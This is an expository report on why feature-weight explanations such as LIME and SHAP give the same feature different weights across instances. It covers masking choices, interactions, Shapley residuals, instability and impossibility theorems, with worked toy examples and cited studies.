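# Why feature weights differ between instances, and how rules and higher-dimensional descriptions capture feature interactions

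## What is a feature-weight explanation?

A feature-weight explanation is a list of numbers that divides one prediction of a machine-learning model among the input features. For a declined loan application, the weights might be −0.4 for existing debt, −0.2 for income and +0.1 for age. The best-known tools for producing these lists are LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017), which both return one number per feature. A feature's effect on the output often depends on the other features, so its weight can be positive in one case and negative in another. A known weakness of this format is that it does not show which other features are responsible. Researchers have proposed richer formats, such as if-then rules, plots of the output over two or more features, separate explanations for separate parts of the input space, and weights for groups of features.

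In this report, a model is a function f that takes an input and returns a number, such as the probability that an applicant will repay. An instance is one input, such as an applicant or a sentence. A feature is one part of an instance, such as the applicant's age or the presence of a certain word. A feature weight, which many papers call an attribution, is the number that an explanation assigns to one feature for one prediction.

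### One prediction or a whole model

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME with the example of a patient whom a model diagnoses with flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can compare this list with medical knowledge before acting. The explanation is local because it covers only one patient, whereas a global explanation describes the model's behaviour across all its inputs. A feature that matters a great deal across all patients may matter little for this one, or the reverse may be true. For engineering work, *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026) recommends global methods for finding the dominant variables and checking overall trends, and local methods for examining a failure or an unusual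 design.

Local explanations can expose a fault in the whole model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts, but for one post the explanation gave large weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurs in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples are in the atheism class.

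### How LIME works

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It has to query the model many times but needs no access to the model's internals. For a text, it works as follows.

1. Make variants of the text. For each variant, LIME draws at random how many distinct words to remove, then which ones, and deletes every occurrence of them. The default is 5,000 variants.
2. Query the model on each variant and store the output.
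3. Weight each variant by its closeness to the original, using exp(−D²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ is a width that the user sets. A variant with few deletions counts almost fully; a nearly empty one counts for little.
4. Fit a linear model to the stored outputs. Its inputs are 1 or 0 for each word, present or deleted. To keep the list short, LIME first selects a fixed number of words with the lasso, a regression method that pushes most coefficients to zero, and then refits by weighted least squares.
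5. Report the coefficients as the feature weights.

Tables of numbers need a different first step, because a value such as an applicant's age cannot be deleted. According to *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), LIME by default divides each feature's range into four bins that hold equal shares of the data. To create a variant, it draws a bin at random for every feature, then a value inside that bin. In the regression, each feature is coded 1 if the variant's value falls in the same bin as the instance's, and 0 otherwise. Each weight therefore applies to a range, such as "age between 30 and 42", and two applicants who share all their bins get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise.

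The width σ can decide the sign of a weight, and Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, know of no principled way to choose it. In one of their examples, the word "came" gets a negative weight at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2, with the default at 0.25. A more basic problem, which Ribeiro and colleagues point out, is that if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the instance, there may be no linear model that fits it. The user can at least check how good the fit is by using the variants and their outputs.

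### The Shapley value

SHAP estimates a quantity from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a joint payoff among players: let the players arrive in a random order, record what each adds on arrival, and average over all orders. In an explanation the features are the players. Write v(S) for the model's output when only the features in the set S are present, and d for the number of features. The Shapley value of feature i is

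φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i.

For example, a toy sentiment model could score a text as g − b + 2nb − 2ng, where g, b and n are 1 if the words "good", "bad" and "not" are present and 0 otherwise. "Good" scores 1, "bad" scores −1, and "not" reverses either. For the text "not good", v is 0 with no words, 1 with "good" alone, 0 with "not" alone and −1 with both. If "good" is added first, it raises v by 1, and "not" then lowers it by 2. If "not" is added first, it leaves v unchanged, and "good" then lowers it by 1. Averaging over the two orders gives "good" a Shapley value of 0 and "not" a value of −1.

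These add up to −1, the score of the full text minus the score of the empty one. The total equals this difference for every model, because adding the features one at a time, in any order, changes the value from v(∅), the value with no features present, to the full prediction.

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) combined this approach with LIME under the name SHAP. They proved that, for a given treatment of absent features, Shapley values are the only additive weights with three properties. First, the weights plus a constant equal the prediction. Second, an absent feature gets a weight of zero. Third, if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever other features are present, its weight does not fall.

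Exact calculation requires 2ᵈ values of v, which is generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP instead estimates the Shapley values using LIME's regression with a different closeness weight. A variant with k of the d features present gets the weight (d − 1) / [C(d, k) × k × (d − k)], where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from d. If the regression includes every possible variant, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values, but in practice the program uses a sample of variants. The weight is infinite for the full and empty variants, which forces the coefficients to add up to the difference between v for the full variant and v for the empty one. LIME's closeness weight doesn't impose this constraint, so its coefficients may have a different sum.

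### What it means for a feature to be absent

We can delete a word from a text, but a loan model requires an income for every applicant, so we remove income by replacing it with another value. This is called masking. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes three versions. In the table, x is the instance, X is a random input from the data, and b is a fixed input.

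| Masking | v(S) | The Shapley values sum to |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: fixed replacement values | f(x_S, b_rest) | prediction minus the output at b |
| Marginal: values drawn regardless of the features in S | E[f(x_S, X_rest)] | prediction minus average prediction |
| Conditional: values drawn given the features in S | E[f(X) given X_S = x_S] | prediction minus average prediction |

Marginal and conditional masking agree when the features are independent, but can differ greatly when they are not. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) gives an example with two features that are either both 0 or both 1, with equal probability. For the model x₁ + x₂, marginal masking gives feature 1 a Shapley value of x₁ − ½. The calculation uses the model's outputs at (1, 0) and (0, 1), inputs that never occur in the data.

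For the model f = x₁, which ignores feature 2, marginal masking on the same data gives feature 1 a weight of ½ and feature 2 a weight of 0 at the instance (1, 1). Under conditional masking, knowing either feature reveals the other, so either one alone raises the expected output from ½ to 1, and each gets a weight of ¼. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) contains a similar example, in which a feature with a coefficient of zero gets as much credit under conditional masking as a feature the model uses.

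Specialists disagree about whether to use marginal or conditional masking. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum favour marginal masking for almost all purposes, because conditional masking confuses association with causation. They also report that Aas, Jullum and Løland favour conditional masking in risk management, because marginal masking tests the model on implausible inputs. Marginal masking seems better for explaining what the model itself computes, though its weights may depend partly on outputs for inputs unlike the training data. Software users often get marginal masking without choosing it, because Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional masking but then assumed independent features to make the calculation feasible, which amounts to marginal masking.

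### Additive models, main effects and interactions

An additive model outputs a sum of functions of one feature each: f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … . The functions can be nonlinear. A risk score that falls with age until 50 and then rises is still additive if the age curve is the same for every applicant, regardless of income. A linear model is the special case in which each function multiplies its feature by a fixed coefficient.

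Most useful models are not additive, and functional ANOVA (for "analysis of variance") is the standard way to separate the additive part from the rest. With two features it reads

f(x) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₁₂(x₁, x₂).

The constant f₀ is v(∅). The main effect f₁ is v({1}) − v(∅), the part of the output that depends on feature 1 alone after averaging over the other features. Subtracting the constant and both main effects from v({1, 2}) leaves the interaction f₁₂ = v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅), which no sum of separate effects can reproduce. With more features, the term for any group is v of that group minus the terms for all its smaller subgroups. This term is called the group's pure interaction, or Möbius coefficient, and its order is the number of features in the group.

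For "not good", with deletion as the masking, "good" has a main effect of 1, "not" has a main effect of 0, and the pair has a pure interaction of −2. Half of −2 goes to each word, which gives 0 and −1 again, because a Shapley value always equals the feature's main effect plus an equal share of every pure interaction it takes part in. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) bases its classification of explanation methods on this known result. It illustrates the result with x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, where the features are independent and average zero. The Shapley value of feature 1 is x₁ + ½x₁x₂ + ⅓x₁x₂x₃. At (1, 1, 1) this is 11/6, and the total doesn't show that 1 came from the main effect and 5/6 from interactions.

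The decomposition depends on how features are masked. Under baseline masking, a term βx₁x₂ produces the interaction β(x₁ − b₁)(x₂ − b₂), and the rest of the product goes into the constant and the main effects. The size of an interaction is therefore always relative to some reference point. Fumagalli and colleagues show that, for features with a joint normal distribution, conditional masking gives a linear model a non-zero interaction term when the features are correlated, even though the model is additive. Baseline and marginal masking do not have this effect.

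### Three different numbers from one linear model

Features don't interact in a linear model, so it is a simple case for comparing the kinds of weight. Suppose a feature x contributes 3x to the output, and its values in the data are spread evenly between −10 and 10.

The coefficient is 3 for every instance. Lundberg and Lee give the Shapley value for independent features as the coefficient times the difference between the feature's value and its average, here 3(x − 0), and *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) includes a proof. For tabular LIME, Garreau and von Luxburg derived a weight that multiplies the coefficient by a different quantity, the mean of the instance's bin minus the average of the other bins' means.

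| Value of x | Coefficient | Shapley value | LIME weight, 4 bins | LIME weight, 5 bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 10 | 15 |
| −1.5 | 3 | −4.5 | −10 | 0 |

The coefficient is the rate at which the output changes with x. The Shapley value is the amount by which this instance's value of x moves the output from its average, so it changes sign when x crosses its own average, even though the coefficient is constant. The LIME weight compares one bin with the others. With four bins, it is the same for 1.5 and 4. With five, the middle bin is exactly at the average of the rest, so its weight is zero however large the coefficient is. In an experiment with ten features, Garreau and von Luxburg found that moving from four bins to five brought all the weights close to zero, which they reasonably consider a defect.

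The formula for LIME's weights also depends on the type of data. For text, Mardaoui and Garreau found that when the model is linear, a word's weight is about 1.36 times its coefficient times its TF-IDF value, which is high for words that are frequent in the document and rare elsewhere. Their derivation assumes a very large width σ, but the result closely matched runs at the default setting. For images, *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) derives the weight of a patch of a linear model's input by multiplying each pixel's coefficient by the difference between the pixel and its replacement, then adding these products over the patch. Those weights and the intercept do sum exactly to the prediction.

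### How researchers classify the methods now

There are now dozens of methods, including LIME and SHAP, which Sarpong and Commey sort into four families. Shapley methods average a feature's effect over sets of other features. Path methods add up the model's gradient (its rate of change with respect to each feature) along a route from a reference input to the instance. Gradient and backpropagation methods work backwards through a neural network from its output. Perturbation methods, such as LIME, alter the input and measure how the output changes. Sarpong and Commey attribute the differences between methods to five choices: how to represent an absent feature, which reference to compare with, which path to follow, which altered inputs to sample, and what quantity to conserve while working backwards through a network. Because of these choices, two methods can rank the same features differently.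 Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

What most of these methods share is the form of the answer, which Lundberg and Lee wrote as

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … ,

with each z equal to 1 if a feature is present and 0 if it is absent. The formula has no term for two features together. When the model contains an interaction, LIME's regression absorbs part of it into the single-feature coefficients and leaves the rest as error, and the Shapley value divides it equally among the features involved.

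## Why does the same feature get different weights in different instances?

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, trained a neural network to classify sentences as positive or negative, and used LIME to explain its predictions for two sentences, one containing "not bad" and the other "not good". In the first explanation, "not" has a positive weight. A reader who applied this weight to the second sentence would wrongly expect "not" to make it more positive too. Neither explanation is wrong about its own sentence, but the effect of "not" depends on the word it negates, and a list with one weight per word cannot show this. This was one reason Ribeiro and colleagues proposed anchors, which are if-then rules with explicit conditions.

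### The same pattern in the toy sentiment score

The toy score, g − b + 2nb − 2ng, behaves the same way. For "not bad", v is 0 with no words, −1 with "bad" alone, 0 with "not" alone, and −1 + 2 = 1 with both. If we add "bad" first, the score falls from 0 to −1, and "not" then raises it by 2. In the other order, "not" leaves the score at 0 and "bad" raises it by 1. The table compares these steps with the earlier ones for "not good".

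| Order | "not bad": added by "not" | "not bad": added by "bad" | "not good": added by "not" | "not good": added by "good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not" second | +2 | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| "Not" first | 0 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

These weights are exact and involve no randomness. "Not" has no main effect, so its weight is half of its interaction with the adjective. The full interaction is +2 with "bad" and −2 with "good". In any text that contains "not", the word's Shapley value is b − g, which is 1 if the text has only "bad", −1 if it has only "good", and 0 if it has both or neither. "Bad" gets 0 in "not bad" because its main effect of −1 cancels its half of the interaction, which is +1.

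### Weights in an additive model

In an additive model this cannot happen. Suppose that f(x) = c + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … and that we use marginal masking. Then v(S) contains the actual value fⱼ(xⱼ) for every feature in S, and the average of fⱼ for every feature outside it. Adding feature i replaces its average with its actual value. This changes v by the same amount whichever features are already in S, so every order gives the same number, and the Shapley value is

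φᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ) − E[fᵢ(Xᵢ)].

No other feature appears in the formula, so two applicants of the same age get the same weight for age, whatever their incomes. Baseline masking gives the same formula with fᵢ(bᵢ) in place of the average.

Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, proved a more general version and showed that, with marginal masking, it holds even if the features are correlated. They also tested it by training an additive model and running the standard Kernel SHAP software on it. The estimated weights for one feature were almost exactly on the model's curve for that feature.

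A feature therefore takes part in an interaction if two instances have the same value of it but different Shapley values for it. Mayer (2022), in *SHAP for additively modeled features in a boosted trees model*, illustrates this with 82,017 synthetic insurance claims for injuries at work. Mayer trained a model that could use the accident date and the worker's sex only additively, while the other features could interact in pairs. Mayer then drew a SHAP dependence plot for each feature, with one point per claim, the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its Shapley value on the vertical axis. Claims with the same date or sex had the same Shapley value for that feature, while the points for the other features scattered vertically. In a second model, which was additive throughout, being female added 0.32 to the logarithm of the expected claim for every worker, which increased the expected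 claim by about 38%.

Vertical scatter can be large enough that the same feature value gets a positive weight in some instances and a negative weight in others. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) examines a model that predicts heart disease, comparing one patient with the 50 most similar patients in the data. Among those of the same or nearly the same age, some had a positive weight for age and others a negative one.

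Conversely, if every feature's weight depends only on that feature's own value, the model must be additive, because the weights and the average prediction add up to the output. If the features are independent, a single feature whose weight depends only on its own value has no interactions, because pure interactions are then uncorrelated with one another and cannot cancel across the data. This conclusion can fail when features are dependent, because their interactions can cancel. For example, if "good" and "bad" always occurred together, b − g would be 0 in every text, and the weight of "not" would depend only on its own value despite its two interactions.

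Real models are rarely exactly additive, so Günther and colleagues also give an approximate version of the result. For each feature, they measure the average variance of its Shapley value among instances that share the feature's value. If this variance is at most ε for each of d features, some additive model matches f with a mean squared error of at most d²ε. With 10 features and ε = 0.0001, the root mean squared error is at most 0.1. The result also applies within a group of similar instances, where a model may be close to additive even if it is not overall.

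### A slope that changes sign

Numerical features can interact in the same way as words. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that contains the term 3x₁x₂, where x₁ has mean zero and x₂ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of x₁. For each unit increase in x₁, this term raises the output by 3 when x₂ is 1 and lowers it by 3 when x₂ is −1.

For this term alone, v(∅) is 0. With only one feature present, v is still 0 because the absent feature averages zero. With both present, v is 3x₁x₂. Feature 1 adds nothing if it comes first and 3x₁x₂ if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 1.5x₁x₂. At x₁ = 1, its weight is 1.5 when x₂ = 1 and −1.5 when x₂ = −1.

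The weights also depend on how common each value of x₂ is. If x₂ were 1 in 90% of the data, v with feature 1 alone would be 2.4 at x₁ = 1. Feature 1 would then get a weight of 2.7 when x₂ is 1 and −0.3 when x₂ is −1, although the slopes would still be 3 and −3.

Finding both 1.5 and −1.5 at the same value of x₁ shows that feature 1 interacts with at least one other feature, but not which. In a model with 20 features, there are 19 candidates, and the interaction may involve more than one of them. A common approach is to colour the points of a SHAP dependence plot by the value of a second feature and look for a pattern. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) warns that a clear pattern is hard to find when the interactions are complex. ICE curves, which trace the output for one instance as one feature changes, have the same problem.

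Colouring does work in a simple case with a known partner, at least for SHAP. In *Model agnostic local variable importance for locally dependent relationships*, Bladen, Cutler and colleagues (2024) generated 400 points with three independent features between −1 and 1. The label was 1 if the first two features were both above −⅓, and 0 otherwise. They trained a random forest on these points and coloured each point by whether the second feature was above −⅓. The SHAP values of the first feature formed two trends, one for each colour. An exact calculation for the labelling rule itself gives a similar result. When the first feature is above −⅓, its Shapley value is 5/18 (about 0.28) if the second feature is also above −⅓, and 1/9 (about 0.11) if it is not.

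LIME's weights showed no visible difference between the two groups, probably because LIME draws its variants from the whole range of each feature and so bases the explanations of both groups on much the same outputs. Similar LIME weights in two instances are therefore poor evidence that a feature has no interactions.

### Other reasons why weights vary

Weights can also differ between instances for reasons unrelated to interactions in the model. The table gives a check for each reason. It makes sense to check for random sampling first, because noise in the weights makes the other comparisons unreliable.

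| Possible cause | Check | Result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Explain the same instance again with new random draws | The weights change from run to run |
| LIME's neighbourhood width | Explain the same instance at several widths | The weights change with the width |
| A different value of the feature | Compare only instances that share the value | The weights agree |
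| Correlated features under conditional masking | Recalculate with marginal masking | The weights at a shared value agree |

The third and most ordinary cause is that the feature's own value differs between instances. Suppose a risk score includes the additive term (age − 50)²/100, and ages in the data run evenly from 30 to 70. The term averages about 1.33, so age gets a weight of 2.67 at 30, −1.33 at 50 and 2.67 again at 70. The sign changes twice without any interaction. In a dependence plot, these weights form a single curve with no vertical scatter. If few instances share an exact value of a numerical feature, the comparison has to use instances within a range of values narrow enough for the curve to be almost flat.

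### How unstable is LIME?

LIME draws its variants at random, so two runs on the same instance fit the regression to different data and can give different weights. According to *Green LIME* (2025), this instability is the most frequent criticism of the method. Fixing the random seed, the number that starts the random number generator, makes the output repeatable but doesn't remove the sampling error, so checking whether the weights are stable requires several seeds.

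The noise in a regression coefficient shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of variants, so using four times as many variants halves it. Averaging over several runs also reduces the noise. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025) describes a study that ran LIME 20 times for each patient case. Averaging 20 runs cuts the noise by a factor of about 4.5.

How much the weights vary depends heavily on the features. To explain an image, LIME divides it into regions and hides some of them in each variant. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (Telnoff, Boros et al., 2026) compared several ways of dividing scanned invoices, budgets and forms by running LIME repeatedly on each image and calculating the rank correlation between the resulting weights. The average correlation was 0.43 with Quickshift, an algorithm designed for photographs, and 0.98 with a plain grid of 16 cells.

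In another comparison, Telnoff and colleagues kept each block of text as one region and divided the rest of the page into a grid. As they refined the grid from 4 × 4 to 30 × 10 cells, the correlation fell from 0.84 to 0.62. This drop is expected, because more regions mean more coefficients to estimate. But stable weights can still be inaccurate. Even with the 4 × 4 grid, LIME's linear model accounted for only about half of the variation in the classifier's output.

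LIME's stability also depends on the model it explains. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) examined classifiers that take a sequence of events as input. For a neural network, LIME was less stable on datasets with longer sequences, with a correlation of −0.66 between stability and average length. For boosted trees, the correlation was only −0.16.

Other recent measurements are more favourable to LIME. In *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), repeated runs picked exactly the same top features in six of 12 combinations of model and dataset. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) reports ten runs on each of 100 images, in which the rankings of the ten most important regions had an average agreement score of 0.89, where 0 is no agreement and 1 is complete agreement. For two combinations of model and dataset, *ITL-LIME*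 (2025) reports overlaps of 0.79 and 0.87 between the features that standard LIME selected in different runs.

These studies use different measures, so their numbers are not directly comparable. The set of top features can also stay the same while their weights change. Still, the results suggest that LIME is unstable in particular settings rather than in general, and a few extra runs are enough to find out whether a given case is affected.

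Versions of SHAP that sample their variants have the same problem in principle, but some others calculate the values exactly or nearly so. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) found perfect stability for SHAP on two datasets, where its output hardly varied between runs.

### The width of the neighbourhood

The width of the neighbourhood changes the quantity that LIME estimates, so using more variants does not help with choosing the width. For example, a simplified version of LIME could use each of the four variants of "not bad" exactly once. In a very wide neighbourhood, all four count equally, and the regression gives a weight of 1 to "not" and 0 to "bad". In a narrow neighbourhood, the empty text counts for almost nothing, so the regression fits the other three variants and gives a weight of 2 to "not" and 1 to "bad".

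If the toy score were additive, a linear model would fit all four variants perfectly and the width would make no difference. So for features that are either present or absent, weights that change with the width are a sign of interaction. This is less clear for numerical features, because LIME's binning can also prevent a perfect fit.

Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, measured how the width affects the coefficients on a German credit dataset with 1,000 applicants and 20 features. They trained a random forest on 80% of the applicants and explained its predictions for the rest at two widths, one half the other. Between the two widths, 20% of the coefficients changed sign. Coefficients close to zero change sign most easily, and random sampling may account for some of the changes. One can isolate the effect of the width by repeating only the regression on the same variants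 and stored outputs, which requires no new queries to the model.

### Correlated features

With conditional masking, even the model x₁ + x₂ can give a feature different weights at the same value. Bordt and von Luxburg work through the case in which both features are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. If we know only x₁, the expected value of x₂ is ρx₁, so v({1}) is (1 + ρ)x₁. Likewise, v({2}) is (1 + ρ)x₂. With both features present, v is x₁ + x₂. Feature 1 adds (1 + ρ)x₁ if it comes first and x₁ − ρx₂ if it comes second, and the average is

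φ₁ = (1 + ρ/2)x₁ − (ρ/2)x₂.

With a correlation of 0.8 and x₁ = 0.2, feature 1 gets a weight of −0.12 when x₂ is 1, and 0.68 when x₂ is −1. Marginal masking gives 0.2 in both cases, because the model is additive.

*InstaSHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) calls this kind of effect a redundant interaction. It arises because the two features carry some of the same information. In a synergistic interaction, by contrast, the features have a joint effect on the output, as in 3x₁x₂. A Shapley value with conditional masking includes a share of both kinds without separating them. *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (Tan, Hooker and colleagues, 2018) states that when features interact or are correlated, no single additive explanation is correct.

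Switching to marginal masking removes the variation due to correlation alone. If the weights still vary, the model contains an interaction, though it may matter mainly for unrealistic inputs.

As a different check, Enouen and Liu suggest training an additive model on the same data. If it is as accurate as the original model, or can reproduce its predictions, they consider SHAP's explanations generally trustworthy for that dataset. Reproducing the predictions is the stricter test, because two models can be equally accurate and still use the features differently. Additive models often do well on tables of data, but when Enouen and Liu used one to classify photographs of birds, it was far less accurate than an ordinary neural network.

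## Why can the weights alone not explain the difference?

Shapley values combine main effects with shares of interactions, which loses information. A model with 10 features can have 10 main effects, 45 interactions between two features, 120 among three, and so on up to one interaction among all 10. That makes 1,023 effects, which the explanation reduces to 10 numbers. Each of the 1,013 interactions could have any value without changing these numbers, because the main effects can always change to offset it. As Bordt and von Luxburg point out, the weights for one prediction therefore don't show whether the model consists of main effects or of complicated interactions.

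### Two models with the same weights

The problem appears with just two features, for example when we compare the sum x₁ + x₂ with the product 2x₁x₂ at the instance (1, 1), using baseline masking with 0 as the replacement value.

| Features present | v for x₁ + x₂ | v for 2x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Feature 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Feature 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

In the sum, each feature adds 1 whether it comes first or second. In the product, a feature adds 0 if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, which averages to 1. Both models predict 2, and both explanations are (1, 1). But if x₂ falls to 0, the sum falls to 1 and the product to 0. If x₂ rises to 2, the sum rises to 3 and the product to 4.

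The toy sentiment score has the same problem. An additive model in which "not" always scores 1 and the adjectives score 0 would give the same weights for "not bad", but would also rate "not good" as positive.

A weight of zero can be just as misleading. In *Shapley Residuals*, Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues describe an invented admissions model, g + d − 2gd, where g is −1 for men and 1 for everyone else, and d is 1 for department 1 and −1 for the other department. The model admits applicants whose output is above 0. A woman applying to department 1 scores 0 and is rejected, while a man applying there scores 2 and is admitted. If the two features are independent and each averages zero, the woman's gender has a main effect of 1 and its half of the interaction is −1, so its weight is 0 even though it decided the outcome.

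Kumar and colleagues found a similar cancellation in a small decision tree that uses the light level and the hour to predict whether an office is occupied. The tree's average predicted probability of occupancy is 0.24. A light level of 320 raises this to 0.40 if the hour is unknown. If the hour is known to be 10, the same light level lowers the probability from 0.25 to 0.01. The weight for light is the average of these two changes, +0.16 and −0.24, which is −0.04 and looks negligible.

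### Shapley residuals

Kumar and colleagues propose attaching a warning to such weights. Their Shapley residual measures how much a feature's contribution depends on which other features are present.

1. Treat every set of features as a corner of a cube with d dimensions. Two corners share an edge if one set contains exactly one more feature than the other.
2. For feature i, write on each edge that adds i the resulting change in v. Write 0 on all the other edges.
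3. Find values for the corners, starting from 0 at the empty set, whose differences along the edges come as close as possible to these numbers by least squares. The value at the full set is the Shapley value of feature i.
4. Subtract the fitted differences from the numbers on the edges. The list of what remains is the residual.

The residual is zero exactly when the feature adds the same amount to every set. For the sum x₁ + x₂, both residuals are zero. For feature 1 in the product 2x₁x₂, the numbers on the four edges are 0, 2, 0 and 0, and the best fit misses each of them by 0.5. The length of the residual is the square root of the sum of these squared misses, which is 1. With two features, this length is always half the size of their pure interaction.

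A non-zero residual shows that a feature interacts with others, but not which ones. A group's residual, the sum of its members' residuals, can narrow this down. For example, x₁ + 2x₂x₃ gives all three features a weight of 1 at (1, 1, 1) when the features are independent and average zero. The residuals of features 2 and 3 are non-zero but add up to zero, so these features interact only with each other.

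The meaning of a residual depends on the masking method. For the additive model x₁ + 3x₂ at (1, 1), with normally distributed features of mean 0, variance 1 and correlation α, marginal masking gives residuals of zero. Conditional masking gives each feature a residual of length 2α, which comes entirely from the correlation in the data. The method also requires v for every set of features, which limits it to about 20 to 30 features. Kumar and colleagues left open whether people would make better decisions with it.

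### The impossibility theorems

Many users of feature weights want to know whether the output would rise or fall if a feature changed slightly. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that methods that are both complete and linear cannot answer this reliably. A method is complete if its weights add up to the prediction minus the average output over the baseline data. It is linear if, in an additive model, each feature gets the weight it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a path method that follows a straight line from a baseline to the instance. LIME is not complete, so the theorems do not apply to it.

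The theorems also require a class of models that is flexible enough. Near the instance, the class must allow the behaviours that the user wants to tell apart, and further away it must allow functions made of two linear pieces. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition, but linear models do not. The theorems also assume that the feature can vary continuously and that some of the baseline data lie outside the neighbourhood that interests the user.

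A model f with one feature shows why the theorems hold. The feature's weight is f(x) minus the average of f over the baseline. Suppose x is 0.1, the baseline is uniform from −1 to 1, and the user cares about values between −0.1 and 0.3. Inside this range, f could rise, fall or stay flat. Raising or lowering f outside the range changes the average, and so the weight, but does not change f inside it. Any behaviour near the instance is therefore compatible with any weight.

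The additive age term (age − 50)²/100 from the previous section has the same weight at 30 and at 70, although the risk falls with age at 30 and rises with age at 70. This example contains no interactions, so interactions are only part of why weights fail to predict changes.

### What "no better than random guessing" means

Bilodeau and colleagues proved a limit on any rule that uses the weights to decide whether a model's output rises or falls with a feature. The rule's success rate on the rising model it handles worst and its success rate on the falling model it handles worst add up to at most 1. A rule that is right at least 90% of the time for every rising model must therefore be right at most 10% of the time for some falling model. Tossing a coin and ignoring the weights also achieves a total of 1, because it is right half the time for every model.

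The same limit applies to recourse, which means deciding whether an applicant should raise or lower a feature to get a better outcome. It also applies to detecting spurious features, for example by checking whether a diagnosis changes with a watermark on an X-ray. For very small changes, the gradient at the instance gives the correct answer whenever it exists.

This is a worst-case result, so it does not show how often weights are misleading for the models people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also considered simple models of the form axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, with a baseline in which xⁿ averages between ½ and 1, the weight and the slope have opposite signs in 25% to 50% of these models.

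For a more realistic test, they trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. They took 20 test instances from each dataset and moved one feature at a time up or down by as much as 10% of its range. They checked how well the weights predicted whether raising the feature increased the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat guessing on the image datasets.

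These experiments suggest that the theorem's bad cases also occur in practice. However, the result for LIME may not apply to its default version for tables, because Bilodeau and colleagues drew the variants close to the instance, while the default version draws them from each feature's whole range.

### Asking the model directly

The most obvious way to find out what happens when a feature changes is to change it and query the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated how many queries this takes for detecting a spurious feature. Suppose that the output changes by at most L per unit of the feature, and that the user tries n random values within a range of width δ. If the feature has no effect, the test never raises a false alarm. If the feature can change the output by at least ε, the test detects this with probability

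1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries give a detection probability of 92%, whereas LIME uses 5,000 queries by default. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that have to change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection probability above 90% takes about 20,000 queries. Direct queries therefore work well for a specific question about one feature, but searching for unknown interactions with them takes many queries.

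Replacing weights with another short explanation may not be enough by itself. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, start from all the models that a user considers possible and keep those that agree with the observed prediction. They call an explanation informative if it narrows these to a less complex set, where complexity is how well the set can fit random labels. If the model could be any decision tree, neither SHAP weights nor an anchor is informative, but both become informative if the user knows that the tree is shallow.

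An explanation that fails this test may still rule out some models, but the user needs more information. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers could disclose how simple or robust the model is, or provide explanations that hold throughout a region around the instance.

### Averaging weights over many instances

People often combine the weights from many instances to describe a whole model, but a plain average can hide an interaction completely. For the term 3x₁x₂ in the previous section, feature 1 has weights of 1.5 and −1.5 at x₁ = 1, which average to 0. Tan and colleagues found the same effect with a neural network trained on a formula that included x₁x₂, with both features spread evenly between −1 and 1. They plotted the average Shapley value at each value of a feature, and the curves for x₁ and x₂ looked the same as they would have without the interaction.

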